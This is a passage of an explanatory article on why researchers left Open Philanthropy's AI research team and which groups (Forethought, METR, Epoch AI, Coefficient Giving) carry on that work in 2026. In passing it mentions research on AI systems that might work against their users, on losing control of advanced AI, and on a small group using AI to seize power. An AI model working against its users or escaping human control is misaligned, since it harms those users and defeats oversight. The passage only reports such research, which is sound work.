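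Even so, by the time of the interview she was looking for work elsewhere. She was talking to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users, and was on a work trial at METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Both had narrower missions than Open Philanthropy and would let her work in more depth. She joined METR, where she works on threat models and assesses the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

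### Why people left

Karnofsky's departure is the best-documented explanation, but only for Cotra, who saw leadership's demand for her kind of research weaken after he left. Carlsmith, by contrast, stayed for 18 months after Karnofsky's final departure and described Open Philanthropy as "so supportive of genuine inquiry". Davidson and Finnveden stayed into 2025 or close to it. If losing Karnofsky had made the work impossible, they would probably have left sooner.

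Cotra and, earlier, Muehlhauser moved to grantmaking. Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but few people to assess grants, so researchers who understood AI were valuable as grantmakers. The shortage has continued. A 2026 post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars with only a handful of advisers. But Davidson and Finnveden moved to other research groups and Carlsmith to an AI company, so the shortage explains the early moves better than the later ones.

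Openness had also become riskier. In its early years Open Philanthropy had planned to publish its reasons for declining grants, and it had written publicly about the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers as candidates. Cotra said it gave up practices like these even before AI policy became heated in 2023. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that since then some people had been looking for published material that would embarrass it. Cotra thought Open Philanthropy had to be more cautious than its grantees, because many of them would struggle to find money if it got into serious trouble.

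The decline in openness may have hurt a team whose purpose was to explain its reasoning to distrustful strangers. But Cotra did not say that anyone had blocked a report, and Carlsmith and Davidson both published major ones in 2023. The clearest candidate for a report that was affected is a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, which Davidson and Finnveden wrote with Rose Hadshar. They developed many of its ideas at Open Philanthropy and published it through Forethought. The subject is politically sensitive and may have been easier to handle there, but the only explanation Carlsmith gave was that Davidson had moved. Cotra said that the decline in openness bothered her much more when her daily work was going badly.

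By 2025 researchers also had better places to go. Cotra said that if she had graduated in 2022 instead of 2016, she would probably have trained as a safety researcher and applied to a specialist group rather than Open Philanthropy. Davidson, who now does very similar research at Forethought, may have left for the same reason, but this is an inference.

Personal fit also mattered. Cotra wanted constant discussion and a close link to the organisation's main decisions, and she concluded that she had underrated how much her immediate manager and colleagues affected her. Carlsmith thought his background suited him especially well to work on Claude's constitution.

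The team's research on AI timelines may have contributed to its dispersal. Karnofsky said that the prospect of transformative AI within a decade was a reason to stop running a grantmaker and work on safety directly. Cotra and Carlsmith also ended up working closer to the AI systems themselves. Researchers who become convinced that AI will arrive soon may find another report on timelines less useful than helping to prepare. Only Karnofsky gave this as his reason, and for the others it is a guess.

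### Who does this research in 2026

Several outside groups now study the questions that the team worked on. One is Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy began funding in 2022.

Forethought is closest to the old team in its methods. Davidson helps lead it with Will MacAskill and Max Dalton. The group published more than 20 papers in its first year. In 2026 Davidson concluded in a piece for Forethought that a shortage of data would slow AI's rapid self-improvement but not stop it. Forethought was seeking $2.4 million to cover its basic budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. According to its *2025 Fundraiser*, Coefficient Giving had evaluated the group and was recommending it to other donors.

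METR relies more on measurement. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described new data suggesting that recent AI models make software developers substantially faster, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. These data are relevant to Davidson's takeoff model, in which AI speeds up its own development. METR and Epoch AI also built a test in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. By June 2026, agents could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks.

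It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving funds METR. It funded Redwood Research, Finnveden's new employer, in 2021 and 2022. The research has moved outside Coefficient Giving but isn't fully independent of it, because former staff do some of the work and Coefficient Giving funds or recommends several of the groups.

Coefficient Giving still employs researchers of its own. In 2023 Open Philanthropy started a team, led by Jason Schukraft, to compare causes within its work on catastrophic risks. That October, he wrote that the team was developing ways to compare grants on AI with grants on pandemics and making rough estimates of what different grants achieve. The results depended heavily on assumptions about AI timelines and the chance of catastrophe, and the organisation still had no agreed view on either, three years after Cotra had shared her report. Schukraft suggested that the team might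 regularly survey senior staff for their estimates.

The global health side has its own research team. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was hiring people to find new causes, make exploratory grants and evaluate its own impact, the kind of work that had stalled in 2020.

Coefficient Giving was also recruiting researchers on catastrophic risks, at salaries of $319,500 to $416,000. Its advertisement, *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, includes the question of where to set the bar for grants, given expected investment returns and future fundraising. Karnofsky had tried to answer much the same question with a formal model but never trusted the results. Successful applicants would also look for projects that could absorb large sums and estimate how much good those projects would do.

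The advertisement takes short timelines as its starting point ("we may have only a few remaining years to make a difference"). In 2019 Karnofsky asked his researchers to find out whether a belief like that was true. The new researchers will mainly work out how to spend more than $1 billion a year, assuming that it might be true.
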